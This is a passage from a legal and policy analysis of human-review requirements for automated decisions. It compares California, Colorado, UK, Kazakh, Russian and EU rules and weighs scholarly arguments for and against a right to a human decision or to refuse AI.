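Earlier drafts of the regulations covered many more systems. In 2023 the agency proposed to include any system that facilitated human decision-making "in whole or in part". A later draft, described in the National Law Review, included systems that replaced human decisions or were a "key factor" in them, so it would have covered a score that a loan officer relied on heavily. Critics objected, and one commenter argued to the CPPA that "automated" means working without human control, and that the phrase "automated decisionmaking" came from European law, where it refers to decisions based solely on automated processing. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025.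 In its published responses to comments, the CPPA argues that using the technology without human involvement carries a higher risk.

This exemption gives businesses a reason to employ competent reviewers, since doing so spares them the other duties. It also lets each business judge, at least at first, whether its reviewers are good enough. If a lender wrongly decides that they are, it sends applicants no notice, and applicants who do not know that software scored them are unlikely to challenge the quality of the review. The exemption also rests on the assumption that a qualified reviewer removes most of the software's influence, which is doubtful if reviewers tend to accept the software's recommendations.

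### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado's new AI law avoids that assumption. Governor Jared Polis approved it on 14 May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). It replaces an earlier AI act that had not yet taken effect, and covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, housing, employment and insurance.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies if a system's output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people, scoring them or recommending a result. Human review therefore does not automatically exempt a system. Even if a loan officer studies the whole file and makes the final choice, the law still applies if the system's score materially influenced that choice.

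The law firm ZwillGen confirms that reviewed decisions are not categorically excluded, but says a company might argue that the system did not materially influence the outcome if a reviewer examines every output alongside the relevant inputs and applies independent judgment. Colorado's previous law would have made this argument harder, because it covered output that assisted in a decision and was merely "capable of altering" the result. The attorney general may now issue rules on what counts as material influence, including presumptions and examples.

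Human review has a different function in Colorado. A lender must give notice that it uses the system and, within thirty days of an adverse decision, explain what part the system played. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The lender must appoint a trained reviewer who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence and have enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it.

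The reviewer must also "not default to the system output". None of the other tests directly addresses a reviewer's habit of agreeing with the system. This one may be hard to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees in 98 cases out of 100 may be deferring to the system, or the system may usually be right. A regulator would have to look at how the reviewer handled individual cases, especially those the system got wrong.

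The right has considerable gaps. A lender owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law does not define that phrase, but the attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The law also excludes fraud prevention and covers work only where an employer-employee relationship exists or may result. A self-employed driver suspended for suspected fraud, like some of those in the Uber case, would probably have no right to a review under this law.

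So an applicant in Colorado learns about the software even if a competent person made the decision, while an applicant in California may not. However, a qualified person may have reviewed the Californian's application before it was refused, whereas Colorado law provides for such a review only after the refusal, on request. Notice seems the better starting point, because a person who knows about the software can ask for a review, and the attorney general can check whether the company gave notice.

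### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California has added a rule for employees that does not depend on the privacy regulations' exemption. SB 947 became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. Such systems include software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation.

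If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. That person may use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. The employer must not use output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

But the reviewer may also corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the output. If a system recommends dismissing someone for 20 late arrivals, the reviewer could confirm the result by counting 20 late arrivals in the attendance log. This would catch a miscalculation, but not a faulty clock that recorded the wrong times. An earlier version of the bill required a human reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, but legislators replaced this with the duty to corroborate. They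 also removed independent contractors from the bill and cut a provision that would have let workers sue for damages.

The final statute does not define "primarily", so an employer might claim that a score was just one of several considerations. But once someone has shown that an employer used a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This provision refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", although legislators replaced "deactivation" with other wording elsewhere. An employer could therefore argue that the burden does not shift in a dismissal case, but a court might well treat "deactivation" as a drafting error.

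An employer that dismisses an employee mainly on the basis of a system's output must give the employee written notice at the time. The notice must disclose that the employer relied on the system, confirm that a human corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The employee may also ask for a meaningful description of their own data that the system used. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A union contract can waive these rules if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

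### Testing the rule on Amazon's productivity warnings

Suppose software in an Amazon warehouse in California compares each worker's pace with a target and generates a written warning when the worker falls behind. Amazon might argue that the statute doesn't cover the software because it only counts items, and the statute excludes calculators and databases. That argument could work if the software did only count items, but it would be much less convincing if the software classified workers as underperforming or ranked them against their colleagues.

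The warning must also be a disciplinary decision, a term the statute also leaves undefined. If three warnings lead to dismissal, each one looks disciplinary, even if the company calls it coaching. A message that shows workers their pace and has no consequences probably isn't disciplinary.

If the software sent a disciplinary warning without human involvement, Amazon would be relying solely on the system, which the law forbids. If a supervisor had to approve the warning, they could look up the scanning data, see that the worker had handled 70 items an hour against a target of 100, and approve it. That may be enough to satisfy the statute's wording.

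Now suppose the worker's scanner had been broken for part of the shift. The figure of 70 would be misleading, and Amazon could not use it once the supervisor concluded that it was. But the supervisor would have to ask the worker or check the maintenance records to learn about the broken scanner, and SB 947 allows these checks but does not require them.

A warning can be unlawful even when the figure behind it is correct. According to an analysis for the California Senate, state law already forbids employers to punish workers for missing a quota that does not leave them time to use the bathroom or comply with safety laws. SB 947 separately bans using an automated system to break labour law. A supervisor who checked only the worker's pace would not notice that the quota itself was unlawful.

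The privacy regulations might require more of the same supervisor. SB 947 leaves them in force for employers subject to California's consumer privacy law, and their definition of human involvement requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information as well as the output. If the regulations cover the warning, a supervisor who looked only at the scans could satisfy SB 947 without meeting that definition.

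Some decisions also require professional knowledge. Washington State's SB 5395 concerns review by physicians when patients are denied care. A physician, unlike an office worker with a few hours' training on the software, can assess whether a treatment is necessary. But a licensed physician may still not open the patient's records, or may not have time to read them.

### Three reviewers and one dismissal

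A large employer's software might recommend dismissing a warehouse worker for low productivity. The recommendation could go to one of three reviewers. The first approves 300 personnel cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. The second reads the worker's whole file but cannot overturn the recommendation. The third examines the evidence, hears the worker and makes a new decision, with full authority to keep the worker on.

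| Test | Approves 300 cases a day | Reads the file but cannot overturn | Decides afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO's draft | Decision is solely automated | Decision is solely automated | Meaningful involvement |
| California's privacy regulations | No human involvement, so the rules apply | No human involvement, so the rules apply | Human involvement, so the exemption applies |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Law applies; not a meaningful review | Law applies; not a meaningful review | Law may still apply; a meaningful review if the worker requests one |
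| California's SB 947 | Unlawful unless the reviewer corroborates the output | Possibly lawful | Lawful |

SB 947 is the easiest test for the first two reviewers. The first might be able to compare the output with the scanning data in 96 seconds, and an employer could call that corroboration. The second has no general power to stop the dismissal, but the employer must drop the output if this reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The law gives a reviewer who accepts the figures but thinks dismissal is too harsh no power to stop it.

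The third reviewer's decision counts as a human one everywhere, but Colorado's law may still apply to the employer. The software selected this worker's file, and an equally slow colleague it did not flag may never have been reviewed. In that sense, the output still affected who lost their job. The employer could answer, as ZwillGen suggests, that the reviewer's independent judgment determined the result.

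The first and third reviewers may each leave only a signature and a date, so their reviews can look alike to an outsider. The ICO wants organisations to record how the reviewer took part, and Colorado requires them to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance. SB 947's rules on corroboration contain no comparable duty, but an employer that has to prove its case will need evidence. Written reasons, notes of what the worker said and a log of the documents the reviewer opened would help the third reviewer's employer, while a log showing 300 approvals a day would probably weaken the case of the first reviewer's employer.

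## Arguments for and against requiring a human decision-maker

An organisation that wants its decisions to count as human must pay trained people to read files and sometimes overrule the software. Whether the law should require this depends on what a human decision gives the person it affects. Defenders of the requirement appeal to dignity, responsibility, individual justice and the legitimacy of public power. These arguments do not all support the same rule. The law might require a human to make the first decision, to hear an appeal, or only to take responsibility for what the software did.

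Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that any of them justifies a general right. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) covers only decisions by the state, mainly those that officials make in large numbers and with enough past data to predict outcomes, such as bail and welfare decisions.

### Dignity

Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, a white paper for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, describes AI systems as unable to feel empathy or to see people as more than "a mere collection of data points". He suggests that a demand not to be subject to automated decisions touches on basic human dignity. In steps, the argument is:

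1. Anyone who makes an important decision about a person must treat them as a person, and not just as an object to sort.
2. Only a decision-maker who can recognise someone as a person can treat them as one.
3. Software cannot recognise anyone as a person.
4. Software alone should therefore not make important decisions about people.

Premise 2 is the most doubtful, because a procedure can be respectful or degrading whatever the person running it thinks. Huq points out that an official may rank applicants in a hurry or dislike one of them. Welfare applicants, who already face stigma, might prefer a machine that doesn't judge them to a powerful stranger who goes through their failings.

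Human decisions can also treat people as objects. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed a government minister to order a hijacked plane shot down, because doing so would have treated the people on board as objects.

A defender of requiring a human decision-maker can reply that an official who treats an applicant as a file number has neglected a duty, and the applicant can complain about it, whereas software has no duty of attention to neglect. This is true, but an official's ability to pay attention does little for an applicant if the official never uses it. The reply therefore supports a rule that someone must listen to the applicant, but not one that has a clerk sign every refusal without reading it.

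Shany raises a related concern about prediction from group characteristics, because people may want to "un-belong" to a group and be judged as individuals. That is hard if a system scores them by how similar people behaved, as SCHUFA's did. Huq answers that people generalise too. A loan officer who distrusts everyone from a certain street, for example, is no better than a model that does the same. Huq adds that a designer can give software detailed information about an individual.

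### Responsibility

The argument from responsibility starts from what happens after a bad decision:

1. When a decision wrongs someone, a person must be able to answer for it by giving reasons, accepting blame and putting it right.
2. Software cannot answer for anything in this sense.
3. If software decides alone, nobody else can answer for the decision either.
4. A human must therefore make the decision.

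Shany explains why premise 3 might be true. Many companies may contribute to an AI system, and its behaviour may be unpredictable, so a victim may struggle to show that any particular person is responsible. That can erode the right to an effective remedy, which human rights law guarantees to people whose other rights a state has violated.

But a person doesn't have to make a decision to be responsible for it. A manufacturer is responsible for a faulty kettle that no employee inspected, and Vietnam's liability rule treats AI deployers in much the same way. Adding a human may even misplace the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of "scapegoating" the people in these arrangements, and Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that human oversight can let agencies and vendors shirk accountability.

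Defenders can reply that paying compensation is different from answering for a decision. Someone refused a loan may want to know why, and to have a person admit and correct any mistake. A manager who understands the system and has authority over it could do this without having made the decision. If nobody understands the system well enough to explain a refusal, premise 3 becomes plausible again. Even then, banning systems that nobody can explain would address the problem more directly than requiring a human signature.

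### Individual justice

People who write rules can't foresee every case, and a model trained on past cases may have seen nothing like the next one. The argument from individual justice is:

1. Justice requires a decision on the merits of each case, including features that nobody foresaw.
2. Rules and statistical models generalise from cases that somebody did foresee or record.
3. Only human judgement can recognise an unforeseen feature and decide how much it should count.
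4. A human must therefore be able to decide such cases.

Binns (2022) defends premise 3 in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which he understands as assessing a case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them.

Two loan applicants have each missed three payments, one because she forgot and the other because her violent partner controlled the bank account. Their payment histories look the same, but a loan officer who heard both stories would probably see a difference. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach make a similar point in *Proceed with Caution*, where they argue that in societies with deep structural injustice, algorithmic systems left to themselves do not have a nuanced enough model of which cases are relevantly alike.

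Progress in AI has weakened the claim that only people can notice such features. Crootof, Kaminski and Price wrote in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that even the most advanced systems quickly failed when a task or its context changed slightly. Today's language models cope much better with unfamiliar situations. They can read an applicant's letter about a violent partner, so a system can notice that explanation even if the form has no box for it.

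Defenders of human judgement can concede this and still distinguish noticing a reason from deciding that it should count. If the bank's rules don't mention violent partners, whoever makes an exception is making policy in a small way. The bank may not want software to make policy, and a legislature may not want software to do so in a welfare office. This is a good reply, but it is more about who should have the authority to make exceptions than about what software can detect.

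Another difficulty, raised by Huq, is that many legal rules contain a closed list of relevant facts. If a benefit depends only on income and household size, an applicant's unusual circumstances make no legal difference, whether a human or an AI system decides. Individual justice can therefore justify requiring a human decision-maker only where the law leaves room for judgement.

Binns also sees a tension with consistency, since an official who treats every case as unique may treat similar people differently. Access to human judgement may also be uneven. If a bank's officers read only the applications close to the cut-off, people far below it would get no individual consideration, even though their records may look worst because something unusual happened to them.

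### Legitimacy

The last argument concerns public authorities:

1. Officials hold public power on trust, within limits set by law.
2. They may use tools, but may not hand over discretion that the law has given to them.
3. Software that decides alone exercises that discretion.
4. Officials must therefore make such decisions themselves.

Courts and legislatures have accepted versions of this. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Italy's AI law reserves rulings for judges and, as Shany notes, leaves public officials with final responsibility for administrative decisions.

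Critics will object to premise 3. Huq observes that people choose a system's purpose, its training data and the kind of model it uses, so human reasons are part of the system before it classifies anyone. A legislature that sets a fixed income limit also decides thousands of cases in advance, and its members aren't expected to meet each applicant.

This objection works if authorised people made the important choices. When a city council adopts an income limit, it exercises its own power, and a program that applies the limit makes no further choice. But if the council bought a model that a vendor had trained to estimate "need", it may not have known which families the model would rank first. In that case, no one with public authority decided how to weigh a disability against an eviction notice, and Premise 3 is fairly convincing.

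Huq also sees an advantage in leaving some discretion to the people who apply the law. People can work with an open-ended goal, which lets the law develop as new cases arise, whereas a supervised machine-learning tool needs a fully specified one. He considers this a reason to keep humans in some institutions, but not the basis of an individual right, since a political system can also allow for revision elsewhere.

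### Huq's alternative

Huq's main example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Her case seems to support giving everyone in her position a right to have a person review the result.

Huq resists this conclusion because people whom the system had correctly refused could also use a right of appeal. He expects wealth, knowledge and social class to influence who appeals, and doubts that reviewers can reliably tell honest applicants from dishonest ones. A successful appeal by someone who does not qualify may take a benefit from someone who does.

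Whether appeals to a human reviewer reduce the number of errors depends on who appeals and how well the reviewer judges. In a hypothetical example, software refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Two hundred appeal, including 20 of the 50 wrongly refused. The reviewer corrects 15 of those 20 errors but also wrongly reverses 27 of the 180 correct refusals, which raises the total number of errors from 50 to 62. If the reviewer had wrongly reversed only nine, the total would have fallen to 44.

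The total also counts all errors equally, although wrongly leaving a family without a home may be much worse than wrongly paying a grant. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people are convicted. A legislature could reasonably accept 62 errors instead of 50 if the change spared enough families from homelessness. Huq is right that reversing a correct refusal has drawbacks, but they do not determine how many such reversals a fair system should tolerate.

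Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a model calibrated when its predicted probabilities match what happens. If such a model gives 100 people a 20% risk of default, about 20 of them do default. For Huq, the system must at a minimum not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. The right would also include due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves much of the detail to later work.

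Under this right, Taylor could complain that the background check was a bad system. Showing that it was wrong about her would not be enough, because Huq does not consider a single error proof of a legal or moral wrong. That is hard on someone without housing, and it makes her case harder to prove, because she knows the facts of her own life but not the system's error rate.

Huq still supports a form of appeal, based on a person's claim to be judged by a well-calibrated tool. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, an essay for the magazine Psyche, he argues that review should consider the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases.

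Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people need an individual right to contest decisions about themselves, in addition to the audits, impact assessments and other system-wide measures that American proposals had concentrated on. They would model this right on due process but adapt it to decisions that private companies make quickly and in large numbers. One existing scheme they study is the Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets Americans dispute credit card charges.

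The two approaches can support each other. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover a systemic error. If the check that flagged Taylor made the same mistake about other people, her appeal might have been the quickest way to find out. An agency that recorded why appeals succeeded could use those records to improve the system, as Huq wants.

### Accuracy and consistency

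The most practical objection to human decisions is that people make more mistakes than machines. Huq cites *Forecasting Domestic Violence*, a 2016 study by Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes of decisions to release people who faced domestic violence charges. About 20% of those released under existing practice offended again. The researchers estimated that this could fall to about 10% if machine forecasts determined who was released.

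If the estimate is right, requiring judges to rely on their own predictions would expose more people to violence. But the estimate is a forecast of what a different policy would have achieved, and nobody can observe what the people judges detained would have done if released. A tool can also lower the rate by releasing fewer people, so a fair comparison has to include how many people it would keep in jail.

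The evidence on the consistency of human decisions comes from American federal courts. Judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. A 2014 study by Crystal Yang found that differences between judges doubled afterwards. A defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some variation in sentencing has nothing to do with the law. Crootof and colleagues cite a finding that juvenile court judges gave longer sentences in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost.

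A rule can be consistently too harsh, so consistency does not guarantee justice. Still, no plausible idea of individual justice allows a judge to give a longer sentence because of a football result.

Accuracy may even support a right to AI. Shany thinks people could have good reasons to insist on systems that perform better than humans, especially in health care, and might base such claims on the right to the highest attainable standard of health. The legal scholar Orly Lobel goes further and proposes that the law should sometimes prohibit humans from taking part in automated decisions, where they would add error and bias. Crootof and colleagues knew of no such prohibition in 2023.

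Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh, and may never be. They also argue that automation relies too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, a housing office that wants to help the families in greatest need might end up ranking them by recorded nights in a shelter. That ranking could miss a family sleeping in a relative's kitchen, even if the software counted the shelter nights perfectly.

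This reply meets part of the objection. Whether a released person is arrested again is a matter of fact, so there is a strong case for letting the better forecaster make the forecast. But how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail is a moral question that can't be settled with arrest records. Huq largely agrees, and thinks machines should not make decisions that have an ethical component or for which there is no suitable outcome to predict.

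A person and a machine together form a new system with faults of its own, so their separate strengths are a poor guide to how they will perform together. Crootof and colleagues use the name "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of dividing work by those strengths, such as by letting the software predict and a person judge. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which go back to a 1951 list by Paul Fitts for air traffic control. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to regulate the combined system rather than carelessly place a human in it. For a bank, that could mean rules on what a loan officer sees before the score appears and how many files the officer handles in a day.

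Other laws can also weaken a requirement of human judgement. Crootof and colleagues describe a concern that medical software may become good enough for courts to treat its advice as the standard of care. A doctor who departed from the advice could then be liable for the resulting harm, so disagreeing with the software could be very risky even if the law reserved the decision for the doctor.

### The same refusal from an official and from software

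To see which parts of the four arguments still hold when a person and software are equally accurate, suppose a city uses both to decide applications for emergency housing grants. An official refuses Ana's application, and software refuses Ben's. Ana and Ben are in the same circumstances, and their letters give the same true reasons.

Whether Ben lost any dignity depends on what the official did. If the official met Ana and listened to her, Ben missed the human encounter, which *Proceduralizing control and discretion* identifies as a part of legal decision-making that people need in order to feel heard. If the official only read the form, Ana and Ben had the same experience. Huq suspects that the remaining wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference. An appeal at which Ben could speak to someone would give him most of what Ana had. Dignity is a stronger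 reason for a human first decision in criminal sentencing, because a sentence also condemns the offender, and condemnation means little unless it comes from people.

Under the argument from responsibility, Ben has lost nothing if the city appoints someone who can explain why he was refused and correct the decision. He is worse off if every employee tells him that the system decided. The argument therefore supports requiring only that a human be answerable for the decision. That person could be the head of the housing office, who chose the software and can stop using it, even if they had not seen Ben's file before he complained.

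Individual justice is harder to assess, because the example assumes that the letters gave all the relevant reasons. Ben lost only the chance that someone would notice an unusual fact, and there was none to notice. But if the savings that put him over the limit were money he held for his disabled sister's care, an official with some discretion might have asked about them. An appeal could bring this to light later, if Ben can wait. If his landlord is going to evict him tomorrow, a person needs to look at his case before the refusal takes effect.

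Individual justice thus usually supports a human appeal, and a human first decision where the harm is hard to undo. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, comes close to this by giving people a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Binns and Huq also point out that appeals mostly help people who know how to use them, whereas a human first decision reaches everyone, including those who would never have complained.

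Legitimacy is the only one of the four arguments that gives Ben a complaint even though the refusal was correct and his case was ordinary. If the law gives the official discretion to decide who needs housing most, the software had no authority to refuse him. The same objection would apply to a court clerk who imposed the sentence a judge would have chosen. This argument supports having a human make the first decision, because a later appeal would leave the software with the power to refuse in every case that nobody challenged. If the council had instead set a fixed savings limit and the software only applied it, Ben would have no such complaint.

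He would not have one against a private bank either, since it lends its own money and exercises no public power. A law requiring a loan officer to make every first decision would need another justification, and the other arguments rarely provide one for an ordinary loan. They more strongly support a refused applicant's claim to an appeal before an officer who can depart from the score, and to an explanation from a manager with the authority to change the system.

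## The right to refuse AI

A right to refuse AI lets a person legally decline to be served or assessed by an AI system. Some loan applicants, for example, would rather keep software out of the decision altogether than appeal to a loan officer after it has assessed them. Few laws grant this right, and those that do tend to exclude many of the people who might want to use it.

### Before, during and after a decision

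The right to refuse AI is easy to confuse with four other rights. The five differ in when a person can use them and what the organisation must then do, as a loan application shows.

| Right | When the applicant can use it | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | Before or during the application | Disclose that software takes part |
| To refuse AI | Before the software judges the application, or before it goes any further | Keep the software out of the decision |
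| To object | Before or while the bank processes the data | Stop, unless it has a strong enough reason to continue |
| To an explanation | After the decision | Explain how the software contributed |
| To human review | After the decision | Have a person reconsider the result |

People can't refuse a system they don't know about, so the right to refuse depends on the right to be told. A law can still require disclosure without giving people a right to refuse. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, but it doesn't entitle them to deal with a person instead.

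The right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR is weaker than a right to refuse AI. People can object to some uses of their data for reasons that relate to their particular situation, but the organisation can continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh theirs. Someone with a right to refuse needs no reason, and the organisation cannot override the refusal. Article 21 also applies only where the organisation relies on the public interest or its own legitimate interests as its legal basis. A bank that processes an application to conclude a contract usually relies on neither.

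Explanation and review come after the software has produced its result. A person reviewing a refused loan application already knows that the software rejected it, and this may influence the review. With a right to refuse AI, the applicant could have had the loan officer decide without seeing a score.

The CJEU reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban on automated decisions, although its phrase "right not to be subject" suggests a right to refuse. It works like a right to refuse only when a bank relies on the exception for explicit consent, because a loan applicant can withhold that consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so a bank that turned away everyone who said no would find it hard to rely on this exception. A bank that relies on the contract exception doesn't have to offer that choice. Article 22 doesn't help an applicant either if they object to a score that a loan officer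 merely takes into account. A general right to refuse AI could also cover that case.

### A chatbot at the front and a model at the back

Suppose a patient books a chest scan through a hospital's chatbot. After the scan, an AI model marks spots that might be tumours. A radiologist looks at the marked images and signs the report. The patient might want to refuse the chatbot, the model, or both.

The hospital can easily let the patient refuse the chatbot, because the patient knows when they are talking to it and an employee can answer the phone instead. Refusing the model that marks the images is harder, because the patient may never hear of it. If the patient did refuse it, a radiologist would have to read the images without the marks. That is simple enough for one patient, but if the software also puts urgent scans first in the queue, somebody must decide where to place that patient's scan.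 Some scanners use AI to build the image from the raw measurements, so a patient who wanted no AI at all might need a different machine.

The model also matters more to the patient's health than a chatbot does. A bad model may distract the radiologist from a tumour, which is more serious than losing an afternoon to a bad chatbot. A good model may find a tumour the radiologist would have missed, in which case refusing it makes the patient's care worse. But a competent adult can generally refuse the scan altogether, which is riskier, so the harm to the patient's care isn't a decisive argument against a right to refuse the model. A stronger argument is that the right to refuse treatment has not normally included a right to choose the doctor's instruments, and a hospital could reasonably regard the model as one of them.

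A law on the right to refuse AI has to specify whether it covers only systems that people deal with directly or also systems used to assess them without their seeing it.

### Who may refuse in Kazakhstan

Article 16 of Kazakhstan's AI law gives users the right to "refuse to interact with the artificial intelligence system" unless the country's laws require them to. How much this right protects a loan applicant depends on whether the applicant counts as a user, whether being scored by an AI system counts as interacting with it, and what happens after a refusal.

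Article 1 defines a user as a person who uses the system for a function or task, which fits the loan officer best. An applicant might also fit, since they arguably use the bank's system for the task of getting a loan. That reading is a stretch if the applicant filled in a paper form and did not know the model existed.

Other provisions suggest a wider meaning of "user". Article 7 gives rights to "the user, in relation to whom decisions are made", a phrase that fits a loan applicant better than a loan officer. Article 16 also entitles users to an explanation of results that affect their rights and legitimate interests, and lets them ask what data the system based a decision on. An applicant needs both rights much more than an officer does.

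But much of Article 16 is written for people who operate the software. They may read its user agreement and protect their intellectual property in what they create with it, and they must stay within the access they have been given. Even the rights to an explanation and to information about data apply only to the extent set by the user agreement and other legislation. Someone whom a bank scores with software they never use has probably never accepted such an agreement.

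A court could reconcile these provisions by treating applicants as users if they deal with the system directly, for instance through a lending app, but not if a clerk enters their details. The same model might then assess two applicants, only one of whom had the right to refuse it. That result would be hard to defend as policy, but this interpretation fits the text better than either extreme.

Even for an applicant who counts as a user, the meaning of "interact" is unclear. Closing a chat window is plainly a refusal to interact, but it is less clear that an applicant interacts with a model that scores them after they have logged off. If they don't, Article 16 lets them refuse to use the app but not to be scored.

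The exception for legal obligations covers only obligations created by the country's laws, so a bank can't create one in its terms and conditions. However, Article 15 lets the owner of a system set the conditions for its use, and Article 16 does not require the service to be provided by other means. The bank could therefore accept the refusal and close the application.

The patient with the cough is in a weaker position than the loan applicant because they never use the model that marks the scan. The user is most naturally the radiologist. Read literally, Article 16 might let the radiologist refuse to work with the software, though the hospital could reply that labour law obliges employees to follow its instructions. If the patient counted as a user under Article 7, the hospital would have to tell them about the automated processing and that they could object to it. That is useful, but Article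 7 doesn't itself require the hospital to stop the processing.

### The right that Russia dropped

Russia came close to adopting a stronger right. On 18 March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft AI law with several rights for citizens. According to *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (Soloviova, 2026), businesses would have had to tell customers when they used AI to sell goods or provide services without human involvement. In cases the government was to specify, citizens could have refused AI and received the service from a human.

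The draft also included rights to an explanation, an appeal and a human review. The law firm's guide *Закон об ИИ в России* lists a further right to compensation for harm from unlawful uses of AI, so the draft's protections ran from notice before a decision to compensation after it.

The right to refuse was much stronger than Kazakhstan's in that it obliged organisations to keep an alternative channel, a way to get the same service from a human. But it was weaker in that it would have had no effect until the government specified the cases in which it applied. The government could have listed no services at all, a few minor ones, or important ones such as banks and hospitals.

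The obligation to keep a human channel also worried business advisers. In its guide, one firm pointed out that banks, telecoms companies and online retailers had built AI deep into their customer service. Most companies that had introduced AI had already cut spending on human customer service, so they would have to pay to rebuild it as a backup. The firm doubted that they could do so by September 2027, when the draft was due to take effect.

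The consultation closed on 15 April. By 22 June the newspaper Izvestia had seen a more liberal version. CNews reported that this version also dropped a planned ban on foreign AI models. The radio station Business FM covered the change under a headline quoting someone as saying that many of business's fears had been heard. *Russia* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital legislation, dates the removal of the user rights to 25 June.

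The right to refuse may have been dropped in a general retreat from regulating how organisations use AI, rather than singled out by companies because of its cost. The ministry cut much else at the same time. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential council on civil legislation had criticised the original draft for contradicting the Civil Code and undermining copyright, and the revised text also dropped the provisions on liability for AI. The legal scholar Elena Butaeva, writing in the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, counts eight removed articles and believes that deputies hurried because the industry had asked them not to hold up the technology.

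On 5 July Business FM reported criticism that the new version failed to protect citizens' rights, though some companies that disliked parts of it still preferred it to the old one.

The State Duma, the lower house, passed the bill on 8 July 2026. The president signed it, and the official portal published it on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026, and the rest takes effect on 1 March 2027, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

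The final law regulates only large foundation models, meaning models with at least a billion parameters that can perform many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. People who use them have the right to label the audio and video they create as AI-made, and must be able to learn who owns the results. These provisions protect people who make things with AI, but not people who are subject to its decisions. Butaeva objects that the law should have set out the rights and duties of users as well as developers.

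The law also omits the March draft's right to human review. A Russian loan applicant must rely on Article 16 of the personal data law, an older provision that bans significant decisions made by machine alone. That ban may well protect the applicant better than a review on request would have, but it doesn't help someone who wants to speak to a person instead of a chatbot, or who objects to software that only advises a loan officer. The rights could return, since the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said when the law passed that deputies would have to revisit its main provisions by the end of the year, according to the State Duma's announcement.

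The final law does not help the patient. Denuo notes that it excludes computer vision and other specialised tools, which would normally include a model that only looks for tumours. The law might cover a hospital that used a large general-purpose model to read scans, but the patient would still have no right to refuse.

The March draft might have let the patient insist on a reading without AI if the government had listed hospitals. But the duty to tell customers about AI applied only where no human took part in the decisions. Because a radiologist signs the report, the hospital might not have had to mention the model, and the patient might never have known to refuse it.

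### The EU's right to a person instead of a chatbot

In July 2026, *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026) reported that Irish consumers would soon have the right to request human assistance under EU rules that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing.

The rules are almost certainly those of Directive 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026. The department's involvement fits, since a finance ministry would be an odd choice to implement a rule for every online shop. If so, the word "shoppers" is too broad, because the directive's right to a human covers services such as banking, insurance, investments and payments, but not purchases of goods such as shoes.

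The right is in Article 16d, which the directive adds to the EU's general law on consumer rights. If a trader uses online tools, such as a chatbot or automated financial advice, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention before concluding the contract. After that, the right applies only "in justified cases". The trader must provide the intervention in the same language as the information it gave before the contract. Article 16d does not require the intervention to be by phone, although Wilson writes of speaking to someone that way.

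The right to a human is meant to help people understand what they are buying. The article begins with a duty to explain the proposed contract, including what happens if the customer misses payments, and the right to a human supports that duty. A person buying travel insurance could use the right to ask an employee whether the policy covers an existing illness, but not to stop the insurer from calculating the premium with a model.

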